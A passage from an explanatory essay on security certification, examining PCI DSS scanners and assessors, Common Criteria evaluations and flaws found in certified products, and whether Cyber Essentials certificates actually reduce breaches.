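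If Visa is right about every breach, there is more reason to trust the standard but less reason to trust the certificate. A merchant choosing a processor wants to know whether it is secure now, and Heartland's pass was only about two months old when the thefts began. In the 12 January 2026 edition of its list of compliant companies, Mastercard calls an assessor's attestation a "snapshot" and warns that its customers rely on the list at their "sole risk". Companies stay on the list until their annual attestation is 90 days overdue, so an entry can rest on an assessment from some 15 months earlier. In the same edition, one company's attestation is dated November 2026, presumably by mistake.

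Richey's explanation also assumes that Heartland was compliant in April 2008. If Carr was right about the data centre, the assessors had no basis for finding it compliant. Visa's remedy of more vigilance between assessments would not have corrected that error, but a more careful assessor might have.

### Why the breaches can't show whether the standard works

It would be a mistake to conclude from Heartland, WorldPay and Target that PCI DSS is useless. Judging the standard requires knowing about the companies that weren't breached and the companies that weren't certified. Here are some invented figures for 2,000 companies:

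| | Breached | Not breached |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 10 | 990 |
| Not certified | 50 | 950 |

In this table, thieves breached 1 percent of certified companies and 5 percent of the others, as we would expect if certification worked. If they had breached only 5 of the uncertified companies, or 0.5 percent, certified companies would have been twice as likely to suffer a breach. Newspapers could run the same ten stories about certified companies in both cases, so we can't tell from the stories which case is true.

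Removing companies from the list after a breach makes a comparison of breach rates more misleading. If the networks reclassify the ten breached companies as non-compliant, the top row will show no breaches among 990 companies, whether thieves breached 50 of the uncertified companies or only 5. Certification will appear to have a perfect record even if certified companies were originally more likely to be breached. Anyone comparing breach rates therefore has to use each company's status before the breach.

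Outsiders can't easily compare assessment results with breaches, because Visa and Mastercard keep secret which merchants have passed and who assessed them. The Star Tribune instead compared Visa's separate list of service providers with a database of breaches. One match was Hosting.com, a cloud company that passed in June 2012 and was hacked that October. But the hackers got into a server holding information for medical groups, and PCI DSS is a standard for card data, so it isn't clear that this breach should count against the standard.

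Even with all four numbers, a comparison could be misleading, because a large processor is a much more attractive target than a small shop and is also more likely to need an on-site assessment.

### The planted-fault study

A planted-fault test avoids most of these problems. Researchers put known flaws into a system and count how many the assessor finds, so they don't have to wait for a breach or argue afterwards about what was wrong. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) did this for PCI scanners in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*.

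Researchers built a working online shop called BuggyCart with 35 deliberate flaws. Six of these concerned stored data, such as keeping card numbers unencrypted in the shop's database. A remote scan can't detect such flaws, and PCI SSC doesn't expect it to. Scanners could test for the other 29 from outside, and the rules required a merchant to fix 26 of them before passing. They included a database that anyone on the internet could reach, an expired security certificate, and login pages open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form.

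The researchers ordered scans as ordinary customers. They first ran each scanner on the shop with every flaw in place, to measure what it could find. They then fixed only what the results required and scanned again to confirm that the shop passed. Finally, they counted the remaining flaws, which showed how insecure a shop could be if its owner did the minimum needed to pass.

They chose six vendors from PCI SSC's approved list, but two never quoted a price and dropped out. They added two unapproved vendors, having noticed that some website owners used them. Scanners 1 and 4 ran on the same infrastructure and share a row in the results:

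| Scanner | Approved by PCI SSC? | Price | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left after passing | Found, but not required to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Every scanner passed a shop that still had serious flaws. Scanner 2, the best of them, left seven flaws that the rules required the shop to fix, including both SQL injection flaws and a login form that sent passwords unencrypted. Scanner 3, which PCI SSC had not approved, did worst. It required only three fixes, which should leave 26 flaws, but the paper gives 25. The approved scanners found between 16 and 21 flaws and left between 7 and 18. Rahaman and colleagues warned that their sample was too small to show that unapproved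 scanners are worse in general.

Even approved scanners gave inconsistent results. The same shop could pass with 7 flaws at one vendor and with 18 at another, so a merchant who wanted an easy pass had good reason to look for a lenient vendor. Price was also a poor guide, since Scanner 1 cost six times as much as Scanner 4 for apparently the same scan.

Some of the flaws were hard to find from outside. Only Scanner 2 found any of the eight flaws in the shop's web application, and it found just two, although the scanners each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The researchers then ran four general-purpose web scanners to look for web flaws that the PCI scanners had missed. The two commercial products found none, and the two free ones found one each. Automated scanners in general seem to have trouble finding this kind of flaw.

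The scanners also let through flaws that they had detected. All six detected that the database was open to the internet, which the scanning rules treat as an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 required the shop to fix it. Better detection wouldn't solve this problem. The researchers suggested that a strict vendor might lose customers frustrated at failing. As with TRUSTe's seals, the customer paying for the test wants to pass it.

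Scanner 2 also wrongly reported SQL injection in a harmless feature that let shoppers choose a currency, and the researchers had to rewrite that code to get a pass. They didn't set out to measure how often scanners raise false alarms, so the study is much more informative about false passes.

The paper is inconsistent about how many scanners broke PCI SSC's rules. Its abstract says that none of the six fully complied, while the introduction and conclusion say that five did not. Scanner 2 may explain the difference. Unlike the others, it made the shop fix every flaw it reported, but it missed some that the rules required it to look for.

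None of these numbers can be used directly in Bayes' rule as the share of insecure shops that fail. A scanner that finds 16 of 29 flaws does not fail 55 percent of insecure shops. All six scanners failed BuggyCart at first, because one serious flaw is enough to fail a shop. A real shop's result depends on which flaws it has. A shop whose only flaw was SQL injection on the administrator's login page would have passed all six scanners, while one that let visitors browse its file directories would have failed all six. To work out how many insecure shops fail, we would need to know how common each flaw is.

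### What the researchers found on real websites

The researchers collected some of this information in a second study by checking 1,203 real websites that took card payments. To avoid disrupting the businesses, they used only 17 of the 29 checks and sent as few requests as they could. They found at least one violation on 1,135 sites (94 percent). On 1,031 sites (86 percent), at least one violation should have disqualified the site from passing.

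The 86 percent figure depends heavily on a single check. The researchers found that 760 sites (63 percent) loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. A malicious script can steal card details as a customer types them, but the researchers rated this weakness only medium in severity because an attacker would still have to craft the script. They found two or more disqualifying violations on 520 sites, so each of those sites had at least one besides the script problem. Their figures imply that without the script check, between 43 and 66 percent of all the sites would still have been disqualified, depending on how the violations overlapped.

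The more alarming flaws were less common. The researchers found that 14 percent of sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and 5 percent exposed a database port to the internet. No site had a default database password or let them browse its directories. Most of the scanners caught those flaws on BuggyCart, so their absence from the sites is consistent with scans doing some good, although sites might have avoided such basic mistakes anyway.

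The number of these sites that had false passes is harder to determine, because the researchers didn't see any site's scan results. They assumed that most sites had passed, since merchants have to show their banks that they comply. But some of the sites in the 2019 survey may never have needed a scan. Shops that send customers to another company's payment page can often use the simplest questionnaire, SAQ A, which did not include vendor scans until version 4 of the standard. The researchers also suggested that banks might not have been looking closely at the reports merchants sent them.

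### How much the study explains

The study doesn't directly explain what went wrong at Heartland, WorldPay or Target, because it did not test on-site assessors. The researchers said that would be impossible without the cooperation of the firms involved. An on-site assessor can examine databases and question staff, so should catch things that no scanner can. Whether assessors do so is an open question, and the scanners' results shouldn't be used to guess the answer.

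The study is much more relevant to smaller merchants, because they mostly rely on scans and questionnaires. A scan is also a poor check on whether a merchant has answered the questionnaire truthfully. The researchers judged that a scanner could verify the answers to 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive merchant questionnaire. The accuracy of the other answers depends on the merchant being honest and knowing its own systems.

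The study tested only six scanners, two of which were effectively the same, on one website. The results are also from 2019, and vendors update their software constantly. The researchers kept the vendors anonymous because some vendors' terms forbid customers to publish benchmark results, so a merchant can't use the study to choose a better scanner. Such terms also discourage the measurements that could show whether the vendors' tests work.

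According to its *Approved Scanning Vendors*, PCI SSC tests each vendor's scanner before approving it, requires re-approval every year, and marks vendors that have broken its rules as "In Remediation". The four approved scanners had therefore passed PCI SSC's tests, yet each missed between 8 and 13 of BuggyCart's 29 testable flaws. One possible reason is that vendors learn what is on PCI SSC's test sites and tune their scanners to it.

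When the researchers shared their findings, PCI SSC told them that preventing this was a priority and that it kept changing the tests. It passed their paper to the companies that host its test sites, and said that it routinely warns or removes scanners after feedback from customers. But customers can rarely give this feedback, because a merchant with a false pass usually doesn't know that the scanner missed something. PCI SSC also said that its test sites leave out flaws that score below 4 on a ten-point severity scale. That can't explain the missed SQL injection flaws, which score 9.8.

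The clearest change since the study is that more merchants get scanned. PCI SSC added vendor scans to the SAQ A questionnaire because attackers were breaching the merchants that use it "at alarming rates". PCI SSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also lists a further revision of SAQ A and new guidance on managing vulnerabilities. Scanning more merchants should catch more of the flaws that scanners find well, but it will help a merchant with SQL injection on its login page only if the scanners have also improved.

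## What does a Common Criteria certificate cover, and what flaws turned up in certified products?

Some of the payment-card scanners cost only a few hundred dollars a year, which may help explain why they missed things. Common Criteria, the main international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, is far more demanding. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that an evaluation takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Laboratory staff study the product's design documents and test the product, and government agencies use the certificates to decide which firewalls, routers and operating systems they can buy. Researchers have still found serious flaws in certified products, including some with high ratings. These flaws had different causes, and only some of the flaws reflect badly on the laboratories.

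### From the Ware report to Common Criteria

In the late 1960s, the US military began using computers that many people could share at once, not all of whom had clearance to see everything stored on them. A task force chaired by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation studied how to protect the classified information. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, set out its recommendations, which included three types of certification:

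- Design certification establishes that the safeguards in the hardware and software work as intended.
- Installation certification establishes that the safeguards are working in the computer as installed, and that the organisation's procedures support them.
- Recertification repeats some of the checks from time to time, and after any malfunction, maintenance or modification.

Ware wanted the people who certified a design to be independent of both its designers and the agency that would use it. For sensitive systems, he wanted some of their break-in attempts to be unannounced. He acknowledged that certification was "not a fully developed technique" and that it was virtually impossible to verify that a large software system had no errors.

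The military turned these ideas into criteria for commercial products in 1983, in the Orange Book. The version from the Department of Defense (1985) rated products from D (minimal protection) to A (verified protection), with numbered classes in between. Government evaluators did the testing, and higher ratings required more of it. For a C rating, a team of at least two people spent at least 20 hours at the machine and devised at least five attacks of their own. For an A rating, at least three people spent 50 hours each and devised at least 25 attacks. The department warned that a rating did not certify a product for use in any particular setting, which preserved Ware's distinction between a design and an installation.

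Only 15 of the 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998 were in the top three classes, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by one of the Orange Book's reviewers. Customers showed little interest in products in those classes. The government then concentrated on getting makers to the much lower class C2. A panellist quoted in the National Academies' *Summary of Closing Session* said of C2 that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't".

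European countries had their own criteria, so a maker that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations. Common Criteria replaced both sets in 1999. By then, independent researchers had begun to publish flaws in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others. He gives no figures, but other researchers have since counted the vulnerabilities in certified products.

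### How an evaluation works

Suppose that the maker of the hospital's door lock applies for a Common Criteria certificate. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, a study by a former evaluator, describes the process, which would go roughly like this:

1. The maker defines the target of evaluation, which is the part of the product that the laboratory will examine. Everything else belongs to the "operational environment". The maker could include the lock and its phone app and leave out the website.
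2. The maker writes a security target, a document listing the product's security claims. The laboratory checks the product against these claims and nothing else.
3. The maker may base its claims on a protection profile, a published set of requirements for a whole category of products.
4. The maker hires an accredited laboratory. The evaluators follow the maker's own instructions to put the lock into its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings that the certificate will cover.
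5. The evaluators run tests, look for vulnerabilities and write a technical report.
6. A national scheme, such as the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in the US, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

The scheme publishes the security target and a short certification report, but not the laboratory's technical report. Buyers can therefore see what the maker claimed, but not how thoroughly the evaluators tested each claim.

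If the maker releases a security patch, the hospital must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep a lock with a known flaw. Schemes have a process for extending certificates to minor updates, but Patel observes that it is slower than attackers are.

### Where practice left Ware's advice

*How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) compared modern schemes with Ware's 1970 report. Ware's testers worked for the authority responsible for the computer system. Under Common Criteria, the maker chooses and pays the laboratory and can therefore look for a lenient one, as merchants can with card scanners. The national scheme is supposed to prevent this, since it reviews each evaluation and can revoke a laboratory's licence. However, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, and laboratories with high standards complained that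 they had lost business.

Common Criteria also provides only the first of Ware's three types of certification. Nobody checks whether a buyer has installed the product properly. Recertification is weak too. Certificates for card-payment terminals expire, but usually only after the maker has stopped selling the terminal. The researchers suggested that schemes should also recertify products when criminals learn new techniques.

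Ware also worried about systems that combine certified and uncertified parts, because he wasn't sure any test could show that the boundary between them would hold. The IBM 4758, a device that stored banks' encryption keys, justified his worry. It held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment, and an intruder would have had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled how keys could leave the device. That software accepted a strong key made by joining halves of two weak ones, and an attacker could find the weak keys by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. Without physically tampering with the device, the attacker could then have it export its most sensitive keys encrypted under a key he already knew.

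### What an assurance level grades

Many Common Criteria certificates carry an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7. NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* defines an EAL as a set of assurance requirements at one point on a predefined scale. These requirements cover how the maker developed the product and how closely the evaluators examined it, including how much of it the tests covered and how skilled an attacker the evaluators assumed in their vulnerability analysis.

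A higher evaluation assurance level (EAL) gives a buyer more reason to believe the claims in the security target, but those claims may be modest. Suppose one firewall has an EAL4 certificate for three security functions, and another has an EAL2 certificate for twenty. The buyer can be more confident that the first firewall's three functions work, but the second may be the safer purchase. The assumptions about how a product will be used matter just as much. One version of Windows, for example, earned EAL4 for use by a well-managed community with no hostile users.

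Differences like these made certificates hard to compare. NIAP, the US scheme, stopped accepting level-based evaluations in 2013 because it wanted achievable, repeatable and testable results, according to *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*, a page by the equipment vendor Black Box. A product must now show "exact conformance" to the NIAP-approved profile for its category, meeting that profile's requirements and claiming no others. Lipner's history suggests another motive, since some national schemes had begun to question the whole process by 2005 and the members eventually concluded that detailed product examinations had brought no benefit.

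Exact conformance should improve reliability, because every laboratory runs the same prescribed tests on every firewall. It also makes it harder for a maker to leave important parts of a product out of the evaluation. *Understanding Policy Letter 12 Core Functionality*, from the testing company atsec, quotes a NIAP rule that a profile must cover the primary purpose for which a product is marketed.

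The profile-based evaluations that Patel describes have less depth. Evaluators search public sources for known flaws, then test whatever ideas the search suggests. They assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge, although the products that governments buy are likely to attract much more capable attackers. Much of the rest of the world still uses evaluation assurance levels.

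### Four flaws in evaluated products

The crudest well-known flaw was in the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their card PINs. The protection profile for such terminals required them to resist or detect any device added to record PINs. Murdoch and colleagues reported that a criminal could defeat the i3300 by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs unencrypted. A compartment in the back had room for the recording device. The laboratory missed this attack even though the profile covered it and it needed no new technique.

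But the i3300 had no Common Criteria certificate. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it for a scheme run by APACS, the UK banks' representative body, and no government scheme had reviewed the work. APACS called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", and few shopkeepers would notice the difference between that and "certified". The researchers could not find out which laboratory was responsible, and APACS's scheme had removed the main threat that keeps laboratories careful. The case therefore shows how badly a laboratory can perform when no government scheme reviews its work, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes get past a government review.

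ROCA, a much subtler flaw in Infineon chips, became public in 2017. The chips generated encryption keys in a way that let attackers work out the private key. The certificates for some of the chips named the faulty software library, so key generation was in scope. Some of the chips also had high assurance levels, at which the evaluators had considered highly capable attackers. Patel attributes the failure to cryptanalysis that the evaluators could not have planned for, which seems mostly fair. But people could later identify vulnerable keys by their statistical properties alone, so evaluators could have found the pattern if they had known to look for it.

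The ROCA flaw spread widely because other makers had built Infineon's chips into their own certified products. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates to it directly and found another 119 that referred to those 16. An incident memo went to every EU member state in June 2017, but it named other products, and the Estonian government learned only in September that its national identity cards were vulnerable.

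TPM-Fail and Minerva, both from 2019, exploited variations in how long a chip takes to produce a digital signature. An attacker who times enough signatures can work out the secret key. TPM-Fail affected a computer security chip that had been certified in 2018. Signing is a central function of such chips, and evaluators had known for years that chips can leak secrets through measurable side effects such as power use. The laboratory that evaluated the chip therefore probably missed the flaw, but its test records are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether anybody timed the signatures.

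Minerva is harder to classify. It affected a smartcard certified in 2012 that used a cryptographic library certified in 2009. According to its security target, the library had a secure set of functions and a fast set, and the fast set had no protection against attacks that measure power use. The smartcard's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. If so, the leak was outside the scope of the library's certificate, but the smartcard's evaluators should have caught it. Ware's worry about combining certified and uncertified parts evidently also applies when both parts are certified.

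### How many certified products have known vulnerabilities?

Janovsky and colleagues tried to identify the recorded vulnerabilities in every product on the official Common Criteria website. They found at least one for 88 of the 1,631 products with active certificates (5.4 percent) and 274 of the 3,725 with archived ones (7.4 percent). These 362 products were affected by 3,114 different vulnerabilities.

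The researchers wrote software to check thousands of certificates against hundreds of thousands of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, because there were too many to check by hand. The database links each vulnerability to standard records of the products it affects, which give the vendor, product name and version. For each certificate, the software looked for a record with the same vendor, a compatible version number and a sufficiently similar product name. If it found one, it assigned that record's vulnerabilities to the certified product. Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates and judged 89 percent of the matches correct.

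The low percentages are not evidence that certified products have few flaws, because the software found a matching product record for only 684 certificates, about 13 percent of the total. It would have reported no vulnerabilities for the rest, however many the products had. Of the certificates with a record, 362 (53 percent) had at least one vulnerability. But a product is more likely to have a record if somebody has reported a flaw in it, so the true share for all certified products could be well below 53 percent. It could also be well above 7 percent, and these data can't narrow the range much.

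The researchers found only two distinct vulnerabilities in the public database for the entire smartcard category, ROCA and a flaw in the chip inside Google's Titan security key. Together they affected 23 certificates. The smartcard industry doesn't use the database as its main channel for reporting flaws, so the absence of a listed flaw is weak evidence that a smartcard is secure. The researchers therefore left smartcards out of most of their analysis.

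Other errors could make the count too high. The software counted a vulnerability anywhere in a product, even if the maker had left the affected part outside the target of evaluation. This matches what most buyers expect a certificate to cover, but it isn't a fair test of the laboratory. The software also couldn't detect whether the maker had already patched the certified version.

About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, so the evaluators could not have looked them up. The other 41 percent were already public. Makers may have patched many of those before the evaluation, but not all. Three years after certification, one maker released an update that fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the certificate was issued.

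The researchers read 25 such updates that followed the discovery of a vulnerability. One left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that the feature would stay switched off. Several rested on the argument that the vulnerability was outside the target of evaluation, with the reasoning given in a document that the public can't see.

### Do higher levels mean fewer vulnerabilities?

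Janovsky and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between products' assurance levels and their number of vulnerabilities, although products with higher levels should have fewer if stricter evaluations work. Spearman's rank correlation was −0.02, where −1 would mean that a higher level always went with fewer vulnerabilities and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

However, products certified at higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities on average (the correlation was −0.28, which was significant). Six of the nine individual assurance requirements the researchers examined, including those for test coverage and vulnerability assessment, were also associated with lower severity. This is the study's best evidence that the extra scrutiny does some good.

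However, the link is modest. The paper describes correlations of this size as strong, but one of −0.28 accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the severity rankings. The higher levels may not be the cause, either. Makers may seek them mainly for small, specialised devices, whose flaws could differ from those of a large operating system for reasons unrelated to evaluation. The number of vulnerabilities found also depends on how hard people look. If researchers examine popular products more closely than obscure ones, the counts could hide a real benefit of higher levels or show one that doesn't exist.

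The study had no comparison group of uncertified products, so it can't show whether certification at any level reduces vulnerabilities. It did compare the kinds of programming mistakes in certified products with those in open-source software, and they were much the same.

### Nine ways for an evaluation to fail

The vulnerability counts give no hint of what went wrong inside the laboratory. Patel, who performed evaluations at one NIAP-accredited laboratory from 2019 to 2021, sorts the possibilities into nine classes:

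| Stage or subject | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Scope | The maker draws the boundary too broadly or too narrowly, or assigns security functions to the environment |
| Profile | The product can't meet the profile that the maker chose |
| Claims | The product doesn't behave as its security target says |
| Evidence | The documents or test records don't support the verdict |
| Cryptography | The maker claims properties of components it did not build and doesn't fully understand |
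| Test coverage | Evaluators test most thoroughly where testing is easiest |
| Vulnerability analysis | Readers take a limited search for a determined attack |
| Instructions | The manual doesn't lead users to the evaluated configuration |
| After certification | The product and its settings change, but the certificate doesn't |

Many of these failures only delay a certificate or make it more expensive. Patel traces seven of the nine to decisions that makers could change, and the other two (vulnerability analysis and changes after certification) to the Common Criteria model itself. The list draws on public documents and one evaluator's experience, and Patel does not say how common each failure is.

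An evaluation with too narrow a boundary can produce false assurance even if everybody follows the rules. For example, if a maker states that a company's central directory will check users' passwords, the laboratory assumes that this works instead of testing it. Each assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. Patel blames narrow boundaries on marketing pressure and on consultants who aim for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate.

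Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera whose certification report states that attackers have "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network. The evaluators treated the network connection as trusted, so they probably did not test it. A buyer who installs the camera on an ordinary office network, where a visitor might plug in a laptop, therefore has no assurance against the most obvious attack. The certificate is accurate and the assumption is public, but the buyer has to read the report and recognise that the assumption is false for their building. NIAP's rule about core functionality would help with missing features, but profiles also contain assumptions about a product's surroundings.

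Patel's other example is about evidence. Much of an evaluator's work is trying forbidden actions and checking that the product refuses them. A successful login with a correct password is easy to record. But if the evaluator types a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only some encrypted traffic followed by a disconnection. The password doesn't appear on the evaluator's screen either. A reviewer can see that the device refused the connection, but has to rely on the evaluator's notes for the reason.

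The reason for a rejection matters because a product can reject a bad input without running the check being tested. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a router rejects forged software updates by altering a genuine update and trying to install it. The router rejects the file because the alteration changed its length, without ever checking the digital signature that is supposed to prove where the update came from. The evaluator records a pass, but an attacker who forges an update of the right length can take over the router.

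Patel recommends that makers design products to log the reason for a refusal, so that evaluators and administrators can check it. The evaluator could also run a control by giving the router two updates that differ only in their signatures. If the router installs the one with the valid signature and refuses the other, she has much better evidence that the signature check works.

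## Are certified organisations breached less often than others?

Nobody compared the breached card companies or the flawed Common Criteria products with similar uncertified ones, but such comparisons exist for a few other schemes. The most striking is for Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies basic computer security. Anne W reports in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a 2024 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that certified organisations are 92 percent less likely than others to make a cyber insurance claim. If certification caused that difference, it would be one of the best security measures a small firm could buy.

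A fair test would compare certified and uncertified organisations of similar size, sector and exposure to attack. Exposure varies a lot. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same businesses and charities more than once. Of those with no incident at the first interview, 16 percent reported a harmful one at the second, compared with 57 percent of those that had already had a harmful incident.

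Organisation size also affects the comparison. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that 31 percent of large UK businesses held the certificate, against 0.2 percent of those with fewer than ten staff. Larger businesses also report more incidents, so a comparison that ignored size would make certification look worse than it is.

### The 92 percent figure

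There are good reasons to expect Cyber Essentials to work. Before the scheme began in 2014, government investigators studied attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped them. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers questions about its controls, its board signs off the answers, and an assessor reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems.

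The controls seem to block common attacks. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2019 study in which Such and colleagues examined 137 vulnerabilities found across 20 small and medium-sized firms. The five controls fully mitigated 69 percent of them and partly mitigated another 29 percent. These results apply when a firm has the controls in place, and they don't show how many certified firms do.

The insurance figure is supposed to fill that gap. In a 2024 speech published by the UK government, a minister said "we can now prove" the scheme's benefits. However, the data come from the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. Neither Anne W's post nor the evaluation, which quotes an earlier figure of 80 percent, gives the number of policies or claims, or states whether the certified and uncertified customers were similar in size or sector.

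A bigger problem is that firms may not claim for every incident. The free policy covers only £25,000, and some certified firms told Pye Tait that they already had more insurance elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, 20 of 1,000 uncertified firms that paid for a policy have an incident, and all 20 claim. Of 1,000 certified firms, 8 have an incident, but only one in five of those uses the free policy. The certified firms then make 92 percent fewer claims (1.6 against 20), although they have only 60 percent fewer incidents.

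Careful firms may also be more likely to get certified, but this effect would have to be extreme to explain the whole figure. Even if every certified firm were careful, every uncertified firm were careless, and careless firms claimed ten times as often, the gap would be only 90 percent. So certified firms probably do have fewer incidents, unless the two groups differ greatly in how readily they claim.

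The government can't tell from its own records whether certified organisations are breached less often. In *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said the government knows which organisations are certified but holds no data on whether they reported an incident. He cited the 92 percent figure instead. A month later, Narayan (2026) described the scheme as "shown to reduce the likelihood of a cyber insurance claim by 92%". That wording treats a difference between two groups as an effect of the certificate.

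Pye Tait's evaluation doesn't settle the question either, because it didn't measure attacks. The evaluators surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had one. They reached the holders mainly through the firms that certify them, and did not match the two groups. Most holders (82 percent) were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their own security. Confidence is a poor measure here because it may itself be false assurance.

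The NCSC also describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus and saw about 80 percent fewer incidents. This example is useful because the firms did not simply volunteer. But without a comparison group, it's hard to know how much of the fall came from the certificates. Companies often tighten their rules after a bad year, and the next year is likely to have fewer incidents anyway.

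### Marking out careful firms and making firms careful

Certified firms could have fewer breaches for two reasons. Certification might mark out firms that were already careful, or it might make firms more careful than they were. Here is an invented market in which it does only the first. Half of 1,000 firms are careful and have a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, and the other half are careless and have a 10 percent chance. Most careful firms get a certificate, a few careless ones do too, and nobody changes their behaviour:

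| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected breaches | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 400 | 100 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Not certified | 100 | 400 | 42 | 8.4% |

A buyer who picks a certified supplier cuts the risk of a breach by more than half, even though the certificate has not prevented any breaches. The buyer can choose the safer firms without knowing why they are safer.

A firm deciding whether to get certified, or a government deciding whether to promote the scheme, is in a different position, because the certificate does not make a firm more secure. If the government in this example made certification compulsory and every firm managed to pass, there would still be 60 breaches a year, and buyers could no longer use the certificate to identify the safer firms. Ministers quote the 92 percent figure to encourage more organisations to join Cyber Essentials, but that argument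 only works if certification makes firms more careful.

Certificates can also fail to identify the more careful organisations, because that depends on who applies. Untrustworthy sites were more likely than trustworthy ones to hold TRUSTe's privacy seals. The most common main reason for first getting Cyber Essentials was that government contracts required it, which 35 percent of holders cited. Those firms may be no more careful than their competitors.

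Certificate holders' answers suggest that much of the difference arises because certified organisations were already more careful. Pye Tait asked holders how far they would have adopted each of the five Cyber Essentials controls if they had never been certified, on a scale from 1 to 10. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. The evaluators suspected that people were overestimating their own diligence, and some interviews support this. One large business said that it had 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life, and that nobody would have been keeping an eye on them without Cyber Essentials.

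An experiment could separate the two effects. The government has written to businesses encouraging them to use the scheme. If it had written to a random half of them, and insurers had compared claims between the two halves, any difference too large to be chance would have been caused by the letters. The study would need many firms, since most would ignore the letter, but the government already knows who is certified and insurers already record claims.

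### What happened at US hospitals

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) is the best-designed study of an effect on breaches. It covers US hospitals that attested to meeting the "meaningful use" standards, part of a programme to spread electronic health records while protecting patients' data. Attestation was more a declaration by the hospital than a certificate in the strict sense.

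Kwon and Johnson used two techniques to deal with selection. With propensity score matching, researchers estimate from each hospital's characteristics how likely it was to attest, then compare attesting and non-attesting hospitals with similar likelihoods. With difference-in-differences, they compare how much the number of breaches changed in each group, so a lower starting point doesn't count in a group's favour. If breaches fall from 8 to 5 per hundred hospitals in the attesting group and from 12 to 11 in the other, the estimated effect of attestation is a reduction of 2 breaches per hundred hospitals.

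Hospitals that attested had fewer external breaches in the short term, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation had no detectable link with malicious breaches by insiders.

The design controls for any fixed advantage that careful hospitals have, but not for changes that happen at the same time as attestation. For example, a new security chief might both improve security and complete the attestation. The hospitals were also adopting electronic records, which create new ways for staff to make mistakes. This may explain the early rise in accidental breaches, but the hospitals may also have become better at noticing them.

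Certified firms that detect more of their breaches can report more than uncertified firms even if they have fewer. Suppose uncertified firms have 100 breaches and notice and report 60 of them, while the same number of certified firms have 80 and notice and report 72. The certified firms have 20 percent fewer breaches but report 20 percent more. S&P Global found a similar pattern among large companies, although it rated their information security, not their certificates. Companies that disclosed breaches scored higher on average than those that reported none, and companies that didn't disclose whether they had been breached scored well below both.

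Breaches can also lead organisations to improve their security. In the UK government survey, organisations that had suffered a harmful incident were 2.5 times as likely to gain a full set of the five Cyber Essentials controls by the next interview as to lose it. For those with no incident, gains and losses were nearly equal, at a ratio of 1.1. A one-time survey might therefore find good controls at the organisations with the worst history, misleadingly suggesting that controls don't work.

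Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals to estimate both how compliance affects security and how breaches affect compliance. In hospitals with mature security operations, breaches damaged compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. These hospitals probably had the least to learn from a standard, so the result shouldn't be extended to a small clinic with no security staff.

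Another hospital study, by Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), suggests why compliance might do so little to prevent breaches. Security Magazine's summary of the study, *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018), reports that hospitals using more security systems did not have fewer breaches. Building security deeply into everyday processes did help, according to the study, but it took time to have an effect. An assessor can check in an afternoon that a hospital owns a security product, but it's much harder to check that staff use it properly.

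### Insurers' data on individual controls

Insurance claims data avoid some of the detection problem, because a firm that wants to be paid has a reason to report its losses. The broker Marsh McLennan has used such data to study security controls, though not certificates. According to Computer Weekly, it compares thousands of organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims histories.

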